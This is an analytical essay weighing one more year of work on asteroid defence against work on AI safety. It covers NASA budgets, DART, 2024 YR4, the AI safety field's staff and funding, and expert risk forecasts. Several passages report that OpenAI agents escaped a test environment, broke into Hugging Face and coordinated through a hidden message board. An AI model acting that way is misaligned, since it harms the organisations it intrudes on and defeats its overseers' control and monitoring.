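The White House requested $304.2 million for NASA's planetary defence work in 2026, including $266.3 million for one spacecraft, the NEO Surveyor telescope (NASA, *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement*, 2025). Congress raised the telescope's funding to $300 million (Kiraly, *You just saved NASA's budget*, 2026). Under the White House's plan, the whole planetary defence budget falls to $81 million in 2028, once NASA has paid for most of the telescope. The 2026 budget is therefore a poor measure of how crowded the field is, because most of it goes towards building one telescope.

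NASA's planetary defence office has had the equivalent of about 4.5 full-time employees since 2016, spread across seven or eight people. In May 2025 only one civil servant worked there full time, with help from a contractor. These figures cover the people who run the programme and exclude the astronomers and engineers it pays at observatories, universities and companies. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observations around the world, has more than 70 members from about 30 countries.

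The NASA Office of Inspector General thinks the shortage of staff has held back long-range planning. Two internal reviews identified the problem in 2023, but officials told the auditors that neither had changed funding, staffing or authority. One reason is that planetary scientists have tended to value exploration above work with a practical purpose. This kind of neglect has little to do with the merit of the work. It doesn't reflect public opinion either, since six in ten Americans said in a Pew Research Center survey that monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

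NEO Surveyor will look for the heat that asteroids give off instead of the light they reflect, so it should detect dark asteroids that other telescopes miss. It will also be able to search closer to the Sun. NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready. NASA plans to launch the telescope in September 2027 and has committed to launching it by June 2028. Earlier funding shortages delayed the project by about two years and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

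Grav, Mainzer and Masiero (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expect the catalogue to contain about 76% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres after NEO Surveyor's first five years. There is about a 1 in 650 chance that one of the asteroids added in going from 45% to 76% will hit Earth in the next century. NASA hopes that after 10 to 12 years of operation the catalogue will reach the 90% Congress asked for, nearly two decades late.

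The new telescope and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should find asteroids much faster than existing surveys do. Other observatories will then have more asteroids to track to pin down their orbits. Officials at two of those observatories told the auditors that they had put off maintenance, and one observatory needs to replace two old cameras.

### Can anyone deflect an asteroid?

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The collision changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second and shortened its orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes.

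Such a small push is enough only if it comes early. Changing an asteroid's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second moves it about 80 kilometres a year from where it would have been. It also changes how long the asteroid takes to go round the Sun, which roughly triples the shift to about 250 kilometres a year. At that rate, an asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth would need about 25 years to move aside by the Earth's radius. A heavier or faster spacecraft could push harder, but a larger asteroid would be harder to move, and one 1.5 kilometres wide has a thousand times the volume of Dimorphos.

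The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached Dimorphos in November 2026 to find out what the crash did. ESA wants to know, among other things, why the asteroid moved so much more than simulations predicted. Hera's team presented its first findings, including images of the crater, on 25 November, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*. Over the next six months the team will measure Dimorphos's mass and use two small satellites to study its interior. Engineers need these measurements to predict how hard to hit a different asteroid. The mission cost roughly €350 million, based on Germany's contribution of €130 million, which was about 37% of the funding.

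DART showed that deflecting an asteroid can work, but NASA doesn't keep another spacecraft ready to launch. An asteroid found a few years before impact might still hit because nobody could build a spacecraft in time.

### The warning about 2024 YR4

The warning system had its first real test in January 2025. The month before, astronomers using a telescope in Chile had discovered an asteroid called 2024 YR4, and calculations showed that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. On 27 January the estimated chance passed 1%, the level at which NASA must notify the American government and the warning network must notify the United Nations. The network issued its first ever notice two days later, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). NASA had no official procedure of this kind in 2014.

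The chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1%, then fell to almost nothing in February 2025. A 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon remained until February 2026, when observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled that out too (Live Science, *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals*). New observations changed these estimates, while the asteroid's orbit stayed the same. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts the asteroid's width at about 61 metres and notes that it can't hit Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

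The estimated chance of a collision often rises before it falls. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere along a strip of space that includes the Earth. If the strip is 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it, the chance of a collision is 1%. If new observations shorten the strip to a third of its length and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. A few more observations may then show that the whole strip lies to one side of the Earth, and the chance drops to zero. A good warning system will therefore raise many alarms about asteroids that turn out to miss.

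People successfully tracked 2024 YR4 and told governments about it, but the episode didn't test whether they could stop an asteroid. At 61 metres, 2024 YR4 is well below the size Congress told NASA to search for, so a catalogue that met the target might not have included it.

### Is more asteroid work good value?

Tan's study for CEARCH is one of the few attempts to quantify this. It considers paying lobbyists to persuade the American government to keep a rocket on standby, ready to deflect an asteroid detected at the last minute. Tan estimates that spending $100,000 on the lobbying would avert 1,352 disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to death or disability), about twice as many as the same money would avert if given to one of GiveWell's top charities. Tan had expected a much lower figure.

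The estimate multiplies three probabilities to get a reduction of about 32% in the remaining risk: a 54% chance that the lobbying succeeds, a 59% chance that telescopes spot the asteroid in time, and a 98% chance that the rocket works. The lobbying costs $21.7 million. The rocket might cost as much as NASA's giant Space Launch System, but Tan counts it as only $593,000, mainly because the government would probably have spent the money on something far less useful than GiveWell's charities. If the rocket counted as about $23 million instead, the project would lose its advantage over those charities. Tan warns that the result is very sensitive to these costs.

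The 98% figure comes mostly from how often rockets and crewed missions succeed, along with DART's single success. It is weak evidence about whether a rocket launched at the last minute could deflect an asteroid much larger than Dimorphos.

A more serious problem is that Tan assumes astronomers had found about 40% of dangerous asteroids of every size. That was the figure for asteroids wider than 140 metres, but astronomers had already found about 95% of those wider than 1 kilometre. Because nearly nine-tenths of the benefit comes from preventing impacts by asteroids between 1.5 and 10 kilometres wide, correcting the assumption reduces the total benefit to roughly a fifth of Tan's estimate. The lobbying is then less than half as good as GiveWell's charities.

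Other assumptions made the estimate too low. Tan expected the new telescopes to find nearly all asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2028. That now looks far too early, so the standby rocket would stay useful for longer. The calculation also counts only people alive at the time of an impact. Someone who cares about future generations would give much more weight to the rare impacts that might end humanity, although the surveys have already ruled out most of those.

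Cheaper work may be better value than a standby rocket. The auditors asked NASA for a long-range plan and a better management structure for planetary defence, and adding a few people to the 4.5-person office could help with both. Replacing old cameras would also cost little compared with a new spacecraft. Some of this work has a deadline, because Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide, will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029. The White House proposed cancelling the mission to study it, but Congress kept it going with $20 million for 2026.

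## How many people work on the risk from superintelligence, and what would one more add?

There is no list of everything that could go wrong with superintelligence, so nobody can say what share of the dangers has been found, as astronomers can for large asteroids. People can at least count those working on the risk, add up their funding, and track how fast both are growing.

### Counting the people

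*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) lists the organisations McAleese could find that work on AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from AI systems. It estimates how many full-time workers each has, for a total of about 1,100. About 600 do technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying their inner workings. The other 500 work in areas such as policy, forecasting and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 technical workers and 100 others.

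Only two of the technical organisations on McAleese's list existed in 2008: Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. McAleese gives each about 10 technical workers, but those are later figures, so the whole field probably had fewer than 20 people in 2008. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and Yudkowsky's institute gave up its technical research for advocacy the same year.

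McAleese's count covers people at organisations that call their work AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, objected that many academics do such work without the label. He said his group had 18 people, while McAleese had counted 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese also overcounts in places. He lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but one staff member there thought perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the governance of very advanced AI.

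Other estimates differ mostly because they define the field differently. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* gave an older estimate of about 300 people worldwide. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* now estimates that around 1,000 people work on the alignment and control of AI, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and limiting the damage if they don't. Todd, answering a reader's question, was confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, rather than tens of thousands. The field probably has between one thousand and a few thousand people, at least fifty times as many as in 2008.

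The number of people working on this risk has very likely grown since McAleese counted. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety and gives small grants to newcomers, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, all but 27 of them that year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Some of that money goes to biosecurity, though, and a grant of a few thousand dollars doesn't always produce a full-time researcher.

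### Counting the money

Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, as it reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

Manifund, a platform for funding such projects, has a table comparing the main philanthropic funders. The amounts add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough, partly because money that one funder gives to another is sometimes counted twice. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is also a guess, because by November the foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area. The totals leave out what AI companies and governments spend on their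 own safety staff.

Even so, philanthropic funding for the field, which has a few thousand workers at most, has roughly tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time, not money. An extra donor therefore adds less than one did two years ago, while an extra person who can use the money well may add more. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) reports interviews in which senior people in the field described nearly the reverse, with donors having less money than before and the number of things worth funding having risen sharply. Anyone who chose a career in 2024 to earn money for AI safety should probably reconsider.

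Far more money may be coming. The newsletter The Counterfactual values the OpenAI Foundation's shares at $180 billion and notes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. TNW points out that if AI companies lose value, the money for scrutinising them shrinks too.

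### How large do people think the risk is?

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked and on what counts as a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a survey of AI researchers run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results are still widely quoted, though they are no longer the latest. That year, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures.

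Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that they took the existential threat for granted. If other sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to an even more selective group, the audience of an event at Harvard. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%. People who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event, so this average is weak evidence of what other people believe.

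The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel gave separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

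| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100, from any cause, at 15%, and the typical expert attributed two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

The 10% is not the chance of extinction. A disaster that killed one person in ten would be the worst in history, but humanity could recover from it. But the question leaves out a future in which AI systems permanently take control without killing many people, which the 2023 survey included. So we can't tell from the two sets of figures whether experts have become more worried.

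Sceptics tend to attack the reasoning behind such numbers rather than offer lower ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known argument for the danger in six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems whose goals match human wishes will be much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to use.
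4. Some of the faulty systems will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth claims usually rest on "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable system will seek it. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument needs AI systems so indifferent to everything else that they would ruin humanity to gain power, and he finds no good argument that people will build such systems. Misalignment alone doesn't make a system dangerous, since one that slightly overvalued green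 tea would also be misaligned.

Part of Thorstad's evidence is a conversation in which he told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But such an answer shows only that a model can tell what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about what a model will do when it works alone for days. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They coordinated through a hidden message board, TNW reports.

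The break-in didn't put anyone at risk of losing control of the world, and it doesn't prove that the agents had power as a goal, so it doesn't refute Thorstad's main point. Someone who finds him persuasive should lower their estimate, though probably not to zero, because he shows that certain arguments fail to establish the danger, not that there is no danger.

### How near is it?

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel was asked to imagine a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation and costs no more than five times as much. If it does arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters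 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Those dates now look late. The panel also forecast the results of a test by METR, an organisation that measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, in hours of skilled human work. The experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to succeed four times in five on tasks of about 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was open, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the superforecasters gave even odds for 2028.

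People closer to the work expect change much sooner. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by a Coefficient Giving employee, reports that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect AI to do all AI research and development within a year or two. By September, Coefficient Giving was planning for the possibility that AI would transform the world within a few years, and had set up a team to decide how to respond. Its head of AI grantmaking called the projections uncertain but thought most of the work was worth doing even if they were wrong.

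Employees of AI companies may tend to overrate their own product, and a funder that has just tripled its spending has a motive to see the risk as urgent. But the people who expected slower progress have had to revise their forecasts more. Over nine months, the panel's superforecasters raised their estimate of how important AI will be by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Hardly anyone who makes such forecasts still defends Aaronson's guess of centuries or millennia.

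### Is the field still neglected?

The three-factor formula requires an estimate of all the work done so far. When a field grows by 21% a year, as McAleese estimates for technical safety research, its total past work is about five times its current yearly work. With 600 researchers in 2025, the total is therefore roughly 3,000 researcher-years.

Suppose the total at the end of 2008 was 50 researcher-years. One more would have increased it by 2%, but in 2025 one more increased the total by about 0.03%. If returns are logarithmic and the problem's merit hasn't changed, a year of work is now worth a sixtieth of what it was then. If the value instead falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the total, as Wagner-Döbler's figures for young fields would suggest, a year of work is now worth about an eighth of what it was.

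The merit of the work has surely changed since 2008. Researchers then couldn't test their ideas because they had no system resembling a superintelligence to study. Today they can run an experiment on a capable model in an afternoon. Anyone who agreed with Aaronson that it was too early for useful work should conclude that the next researcher adds more now than in 2008, even though the field is more crowded, because a sixtieth of a large value can easily exceed the whole of a tiny one. Someone who thought the early work was extremely valuable has to conclude that the next researcher adds less.

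Spending on making AI more capable changes the answer, although the formula doesn't count it among the resources. A LessWrong commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. That is nearly three times as many people as on McAleese's whole list, although many OpenAI employees sell or support its products. The commenter guessed that the number of people building more capable AI grows by 30–40% a year. If it grows by 35% and the number of technical safety researchers grows by 21%, the number of safety researchers for each person building more capable AI halves about every six years.

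When companies such as OpenAI hire more engineers, powerful systems arrive sooner, and companies put them to riskier uses before anyone knows how to make them safe. This doesn't directly make safety researchers less productive, but it makes the problem more important and leaves less time to solve it. In Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, wrote that newer models followed their makers' intentions better than older ones, but that the improvement was too slow to match the rising stakes. He thought the worst news was that society wasn't ready for AI and showed no sign of getting ready.

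Governments have begun to react. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Expert forecasters had just given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The public is less alarmed than the experts about some dangers. The typical member of the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while the typical expert gave 62%. So public attention has grown, but it has not yet replaced much of the specialists' work.

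We can roughly estimate what one more year of research would add, starting from the experts' 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. If doubling all the technical work done so far would remove a tenth of that risk, or half a percentage point, and returns are logarithmic, the next researcher-year after 3,000 would lower the risk by about 1 in 400,000. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill some 800 million people, so the year's work would save about 2,000 lives on average. If doubling the work removed only a thousandth of the risk, the figure would be 20. Both figures are large for one year of a person's time, but nobody knows which assumption is nearer the truth, and the true effect may lie outside this range.

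The effect of one more person could also be negative. One reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* thought that Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight. A person who joins an AI company to make its products safer may also help it build more powerful ones. The calculation above assumes that safety work only makes AI safer.

### Who is in short supply?

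People differ widely in how much they would add, which an average for the whole field doesn't show. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025. They had plenty of talented juniors but were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Because each supervisor can look after only a few people properly, organisations hired only people who needed hardly any supervision.

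Supervisors and junior researchers have complementary roles, so what one more person adds depends on which role is in short supply, and a count of researchers doesn't show that. If a group of organisations has ten supervisors, each able to guide four juniors, and already has forty juniors, a forty-first junior would add little, however able, but an eleventh supervisor would make room for four more juniors.

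MATS also found other gaps. Policy organisations wanted people who had worked inside a government and knew how it makes decisions, which is hard to learn from books. AI companies wanted experienced software engineers who could make a product safer without making it worse at something else. Almost everyone wanted "research taste", the ability to choose a promising question without being told.

The shortage of grantmakers is the most striking, because each one handles so much money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If the job stays unfilled, the money usually stays unspent for another year. Hiring someone therefore mostly makes the spending happen a year sooner, which matters a great deal if powerful AI is a few years away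 and less if it is decades away.

The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, was not convinced. He could readily name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to make such grants. He asked why Coefficient Giving should be stuck if this is easy, and why the other fund bothers if it is hard. The reply was that some of those organisations wanted money from elsewhere, that some further spending fell below Coefficient Giving's standard, and that its staff had no time to keep re-examining the rest. New recruits would mostly look for gaps and find founders to fill them, which takes much longer than judging applications.

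A shortage of a particular kind of candidate improves the prospects only of people who fit that description. Alexander also complained that organisations say they desperately need people, then turn down nearly all of the thousands of clever applicants who make an effort. Coefficient Giving answered that it often hires recent graduates, but another reader observed that the examples it gave had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

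Some subjects within AI safety are short of people of any kind. In 2025 McAleese listed 11 people at organisations devoted mainly to AI control, which means using AI systems safely even if they are trying to misbehave, and 2 at the one group that studied how a bad regime could become permanent. Others surely worked on these subjects inside larger organisations, because he put each organisation in only one category. New funding can also change these numbers quickly. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, where 10 of the 11 people listed under AI control worked. In 2024 Todd found it harder than before to identify neglected gaps, but suggested that the field gave too little attention to the misuse of AI, the concentration of power, and problems that would remain even if AI systems did what people intended.

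### When AI does the research

All these shortages could change as AI systems do more of the work. Safety research takes a lot of judgement, such as choosing a question, designing a test and deciding whether to believe the result. It also takes a lot of execution, mostly writing code and running experiments, and AI has taken over that part first.

Suppose a project needs 10 days of judgement and 40 days of execution, so one researcher finishes it in 50 days. If AI agents do the execution in 4 days, the project takes 14 days, and the same researcher can complete about three and a half times as many projects. An assistant hired only to write the code used to save the researcher 40 days and now saves 4. If the agents' work needs 10 extra days of careful checking, the project takes 24 days, and the researcher completes only about twice as many projects as before.

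MATS's interviews fit this pattern. Teams said experienced engineers got far more out of AI agents than beginners, because the experienced engineers noticed when the code was badly designed. Beginners often accepted what the agents produced, and somebody had to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations thought people who invent new lines of research would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the routine experiments.

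That evidence comes from a small number of employers and reflects what they expected at the end of 2025. When a reader asked how accurate the previous report's predictions had been, MATS said it hadn't formally checked, but its impression was that they had the right direction. AI systems have improved quickly since then, and judgement may not stay a human strength. If agents learn to choose good questions and check their own results, senior researchers will lose their advantage over them, as junior researchers are doing now.

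Automation also reduces the value of additional human work by adding to the total research done. If AI agents did the equivalent of 9,000 researcher-years of safety research in a short time, on top of the 3,000 that people have done, the next human researcher-year would be worth a quarter of what it was before, assuming logarithmic returns. On this reasoning, people should do what they can before agents work on that scale, and should prefer work that makes the agents' research more trustworthy, such as better ways to detect false or dishonest results.

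In Windows on Theory, Barak rejects the view that today's AI is already reliable enough to take over alignment research from people. He expects progress to need many rounds of experiments, in which AI will help without being "a magic bullet". He thinks people shouldn't wait, because companies will keep giving AI systems more important work in the meantime. Much depends on whether people can use some models to monitor others. In March 2026, Barak said that perhaps the best news in the field was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion. He urged people to keep checking, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face four months later had worked together to do it.

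Some work will probably need people for longer because other people have to trust the result. Ministers are more likely to act on advice from a person they know, and the public will want a person to be accountable for a decision to release a dangerous model. MATS's interviewees also expected work with people, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. A student who plans to spend three years learning to run experiments on language models is taking a bigger risk than an experienced civil servant who moves to AI policy this year.

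## How do asteroids and superintelligence compare for one more year of work?

Someone who could do useful work on either risk needs an estimate of *R*, the value of a unit of AI work compared with a unit of asteroid work. An existential catastrophe of either kind would cost humanity the same future, so the importance of each risk is proportional to its probability. The three-factor formula then gives

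*R* = (probability of an AI catastrophe ÷ probability of an asteroid catastrophe) × (tractability of AI work ÷ tractability of asteroid work) × (asteroid work so far ÷ AI work so far).

### A worked comparison

What follows is an illustration, because several of the figures are little better than guesses.

McAleese (2022) reports in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10%. Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets was one in a million. By his estimates, AI is therefore 100,000 times as likely to cause such a catastrophe, even though the 10% already assumes that people will make a serious effort to prevent it.

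Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) assumed in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* that doubling the work on AI safety would avert about 3% of the bad outcomes. If doubling the work on asteroids would remove half of the remaining risk, AI work is 0.06 times as tractable. That assumption is generous to asteroid work, since much of the risk comes from comets that no survey can catalogue.

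Philanthropists are putting about $1.85 billion into AI safety in 2026, roughly six times the $304 million that the White House requested for NASA's planetary defence. Ideally, a researcher should count people and all the work done so far, but NASA's budget doesn't show how many people it supports. Using spending instead, with a ratio of one-sixth, gives an *R* of 100,000 × 0.06 ÷ 6, or 1,000.

Someone who finds Thorstad's objections wholly convincing might put the AI risk at 1 in 100,000 instead. If the other figures stay the same, *R* falls to 0.1. The table shows the result for the astronomer, who can do 10 units of asteroid work or 4 of AI work in a year, and the computer scientist, who can do 12 of either.

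| Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | *R* | Astronomer should choose | Computer scientist should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | AI | AI |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | AI | AI |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | Asteroids | AI |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | Asteroids | Asteroids |

If both people believe the AI risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 4,000, they should work on different risks, even though they agree on every figure.

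A person who can't decide between the top and bottom rows should weight each estimate by how likely it seems to be right. If the two seem equally likely, the chance of a catastrophe is about 5% and *R* is about 500. The computer scientist should choose asteroids only if they think the higher estimate has less than about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being right.

### How far out would the figures have to be?

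With Ord's 10% estimate, the ranking would reverse only if another figure were wrong by a factor of 1,000 for the computer scientist or 400 for the astronomer. For the computer scientist to prefer asteroids, doubling the AI work would have to avert less than 0.003% of the risk instead of 3%, or AI safety would have to receive $1.8 trillion a year, close to what the world spends on all scientific research. Even a hundredfold difference in personal fit, the largest that 80,000 Hours allows for, would not make asteroid work the better choice.

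The gap is much smaller for someone who puts the AI risk at 1 in 100,000. The computer scientist would switch to AI if doubling the work there averted 30% of the risk, or if funding fell to $185 million a year. Coefficient Giving alone committed close to that amount to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024. So a person with this estimate could reasonably have chosen AI when the field was young and choose asteroids now.

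The ranking in the bottom row also depends on the generous assumption about asteroids. In *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, Newberry valued further searches twice, once assuming that an impact could cause human extinction and once that it could only kill a great many people. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill used one of Newberry's figures, according to *Paper summary*, an account of their argument. That figure implies that spending $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid wider than 10 kilometres would lower the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 300 billion. This is about 1/300,000 of the risk Ord estimated, rather than half of it.

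If all asteroid work were like that search, *R* would be about 15,000 even with an AI risk of 1 in 100,000. Asteroids are the better choice only for someone who thinks the AI risk is very low and also knows of asteroid work that would remove far more of the remaining risk than the search does, perhaps a defence against comets.

The comparison changes for people who care only about those alive today, because smaller asteroids then matter too. Tan's estimates, adjusted for what the surveys have found, suggest that asteroids will kill roughly 100,000 people a century on average. A 10% chance of losing all eight billion people equals 800 million expected deaths, 8,000 times as many. *R* is then about 80 instead of 1,000, and the computer scientist should prefer asteroids if the AI risk is below 1 in 800. The assumption about tractability is also more believable for mid-sized asteroids, since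 surveys have missed most of them.

### Why the risks can't be valued one at a time

The formula treats each risk as though the other didn't exist, which can lead to the wrong choice. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several catastrophes may do best to prevent only some of them, even if preventing each one on its own would be worth the cost.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some later date. Each will halve what people have to consume, so consumption will fall from 1 to a quarter if nobody prevents either. Society can prevent a catastrophe by giving up 35% of its consumption, both now and later. Welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, which means that a loss hurts more when people are poorer. Adding the two periods gives these totals:

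- Prevent neither: −1/1 − 1/0.25 = −5
- Prevent one: −1/0.65 − 1/0.325 = −4.62
- Prevent both: −1/0.4225 − 1/0.4225 = −4.73

Society should prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. People who have already given up 35% of their consumption feel a second sacrifice more than the first.

In the example, people facing only one catastrophe would give up at most 33% of their consumption to prevent it, so a price of 35% would be too high. If a second catastrophe also threatened, they would give up as much as 40% to prevent just one of them, because people who expect to be poorer gain more from avoiding a further loss. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%.

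Dealing with the worst danger first and then reconsidering doesn't help. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, a society that could prevent just one of three catastrophes should prevent the first. Preventing all three would be better, but the best choice would be to prevent only the second and third.

These results apply to projects large enough to change how rich a whole society is. Martin and Pindyck find that when projects are few and small, the ordinary rule works, and each is worth doing if its benefit exceeds its cost. NASA's planetary defence budget is a tiny part of the American economy, and one person's year of work is far smaller. The astronomer can therefore ignore this effect, but a government considering a long halt to AI development could not.

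In Martin and Pindyck's model, a second danger makes preventing the first more valuable, because the survivors will be poorer. But if the second danger could cause extinction, it makes preventing the first slightly less valuable, because there may be no survivors to benefit. The earlier example of a one in ten chance of destruction showed this.

A single policy may also prevent two catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck suggest that measures against nuclear terrorism might also stop bioterrorism, in which case a government should add the two benefits together before comparing them with the cost. Superintelligence might offer a much larger benefit of this kind.

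### Which danger comes first?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. McAleese explains that a state risk builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation. Asteroids are a state risk because every year brings another small chance of an impact. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and ends once people have come through that transition safely.

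If the transition to superintelligence goes well, the superintelligence could build defences against asteroids or help people settle in space, so that an impact on Earth could not kill everyone. But even the best possible asteroid defence would do nothing to make a superintelligence safe. If the transition goes badly, humanity loses its future whether or not anyone has found the remaining asteroids.

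Either way, today's asteroid work protects humanity's long-term future mainly in the years before superintelligence arrives. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel typically expected artificial general intelligence in 2050. If superintelligence came in the same year, the relevant asteroid risk would build up over 24 years instead of a century, which would reduce it from 1 in a million to about 1 in 4 million. That would raise *R* from 1,000 to about 4,000. NEO Surveyor should complete its catalogue in the late 2030s, so the catalogue would then be useful for little more than a decade.

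This adjustment makes less difference to sceptics. Someone may put the AI risk at 1 in 100,000 because they doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence this century. If they are right, there will be no superintelligence to take over the job of stopping asteroids, so the asteroid risk for the full century still counts.

Even if a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from asteroids, McAleese's estimates suggest that this is a poor reason to hurry to build one. He guessed that each extra year of research would cut the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, while a year's delay would add only 0.0001 percentage points of risk from all natural causes, about a hundredth of it from asteroids. If his guess about research were a thousand times too high, waiting a year would still remove more risk than natural causes would add. Engineered diseases and other new technologies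 might be a better reason to hurry.

### A published comparison

Few researchers have tried to quantify how work on one risk compares with work on another. Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI safety with work on "resilient foods", which people could produce with little or no sunlight. These foods include mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. They could keep people alive if a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or a large asteroid impact filled the sky with smoke or dust.

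The researchers used a method called Monte Carlo simulation because nobody knows the inputs exactly. They gave each input a range of values, such as 3% to 90% for the share of the long-term harm from a nuclear war that preparation would prevent. A computer then ran the calculation 32,000 times, each time drawing a new value for every input from its range. The results show how often one kind of work outperforms the other.

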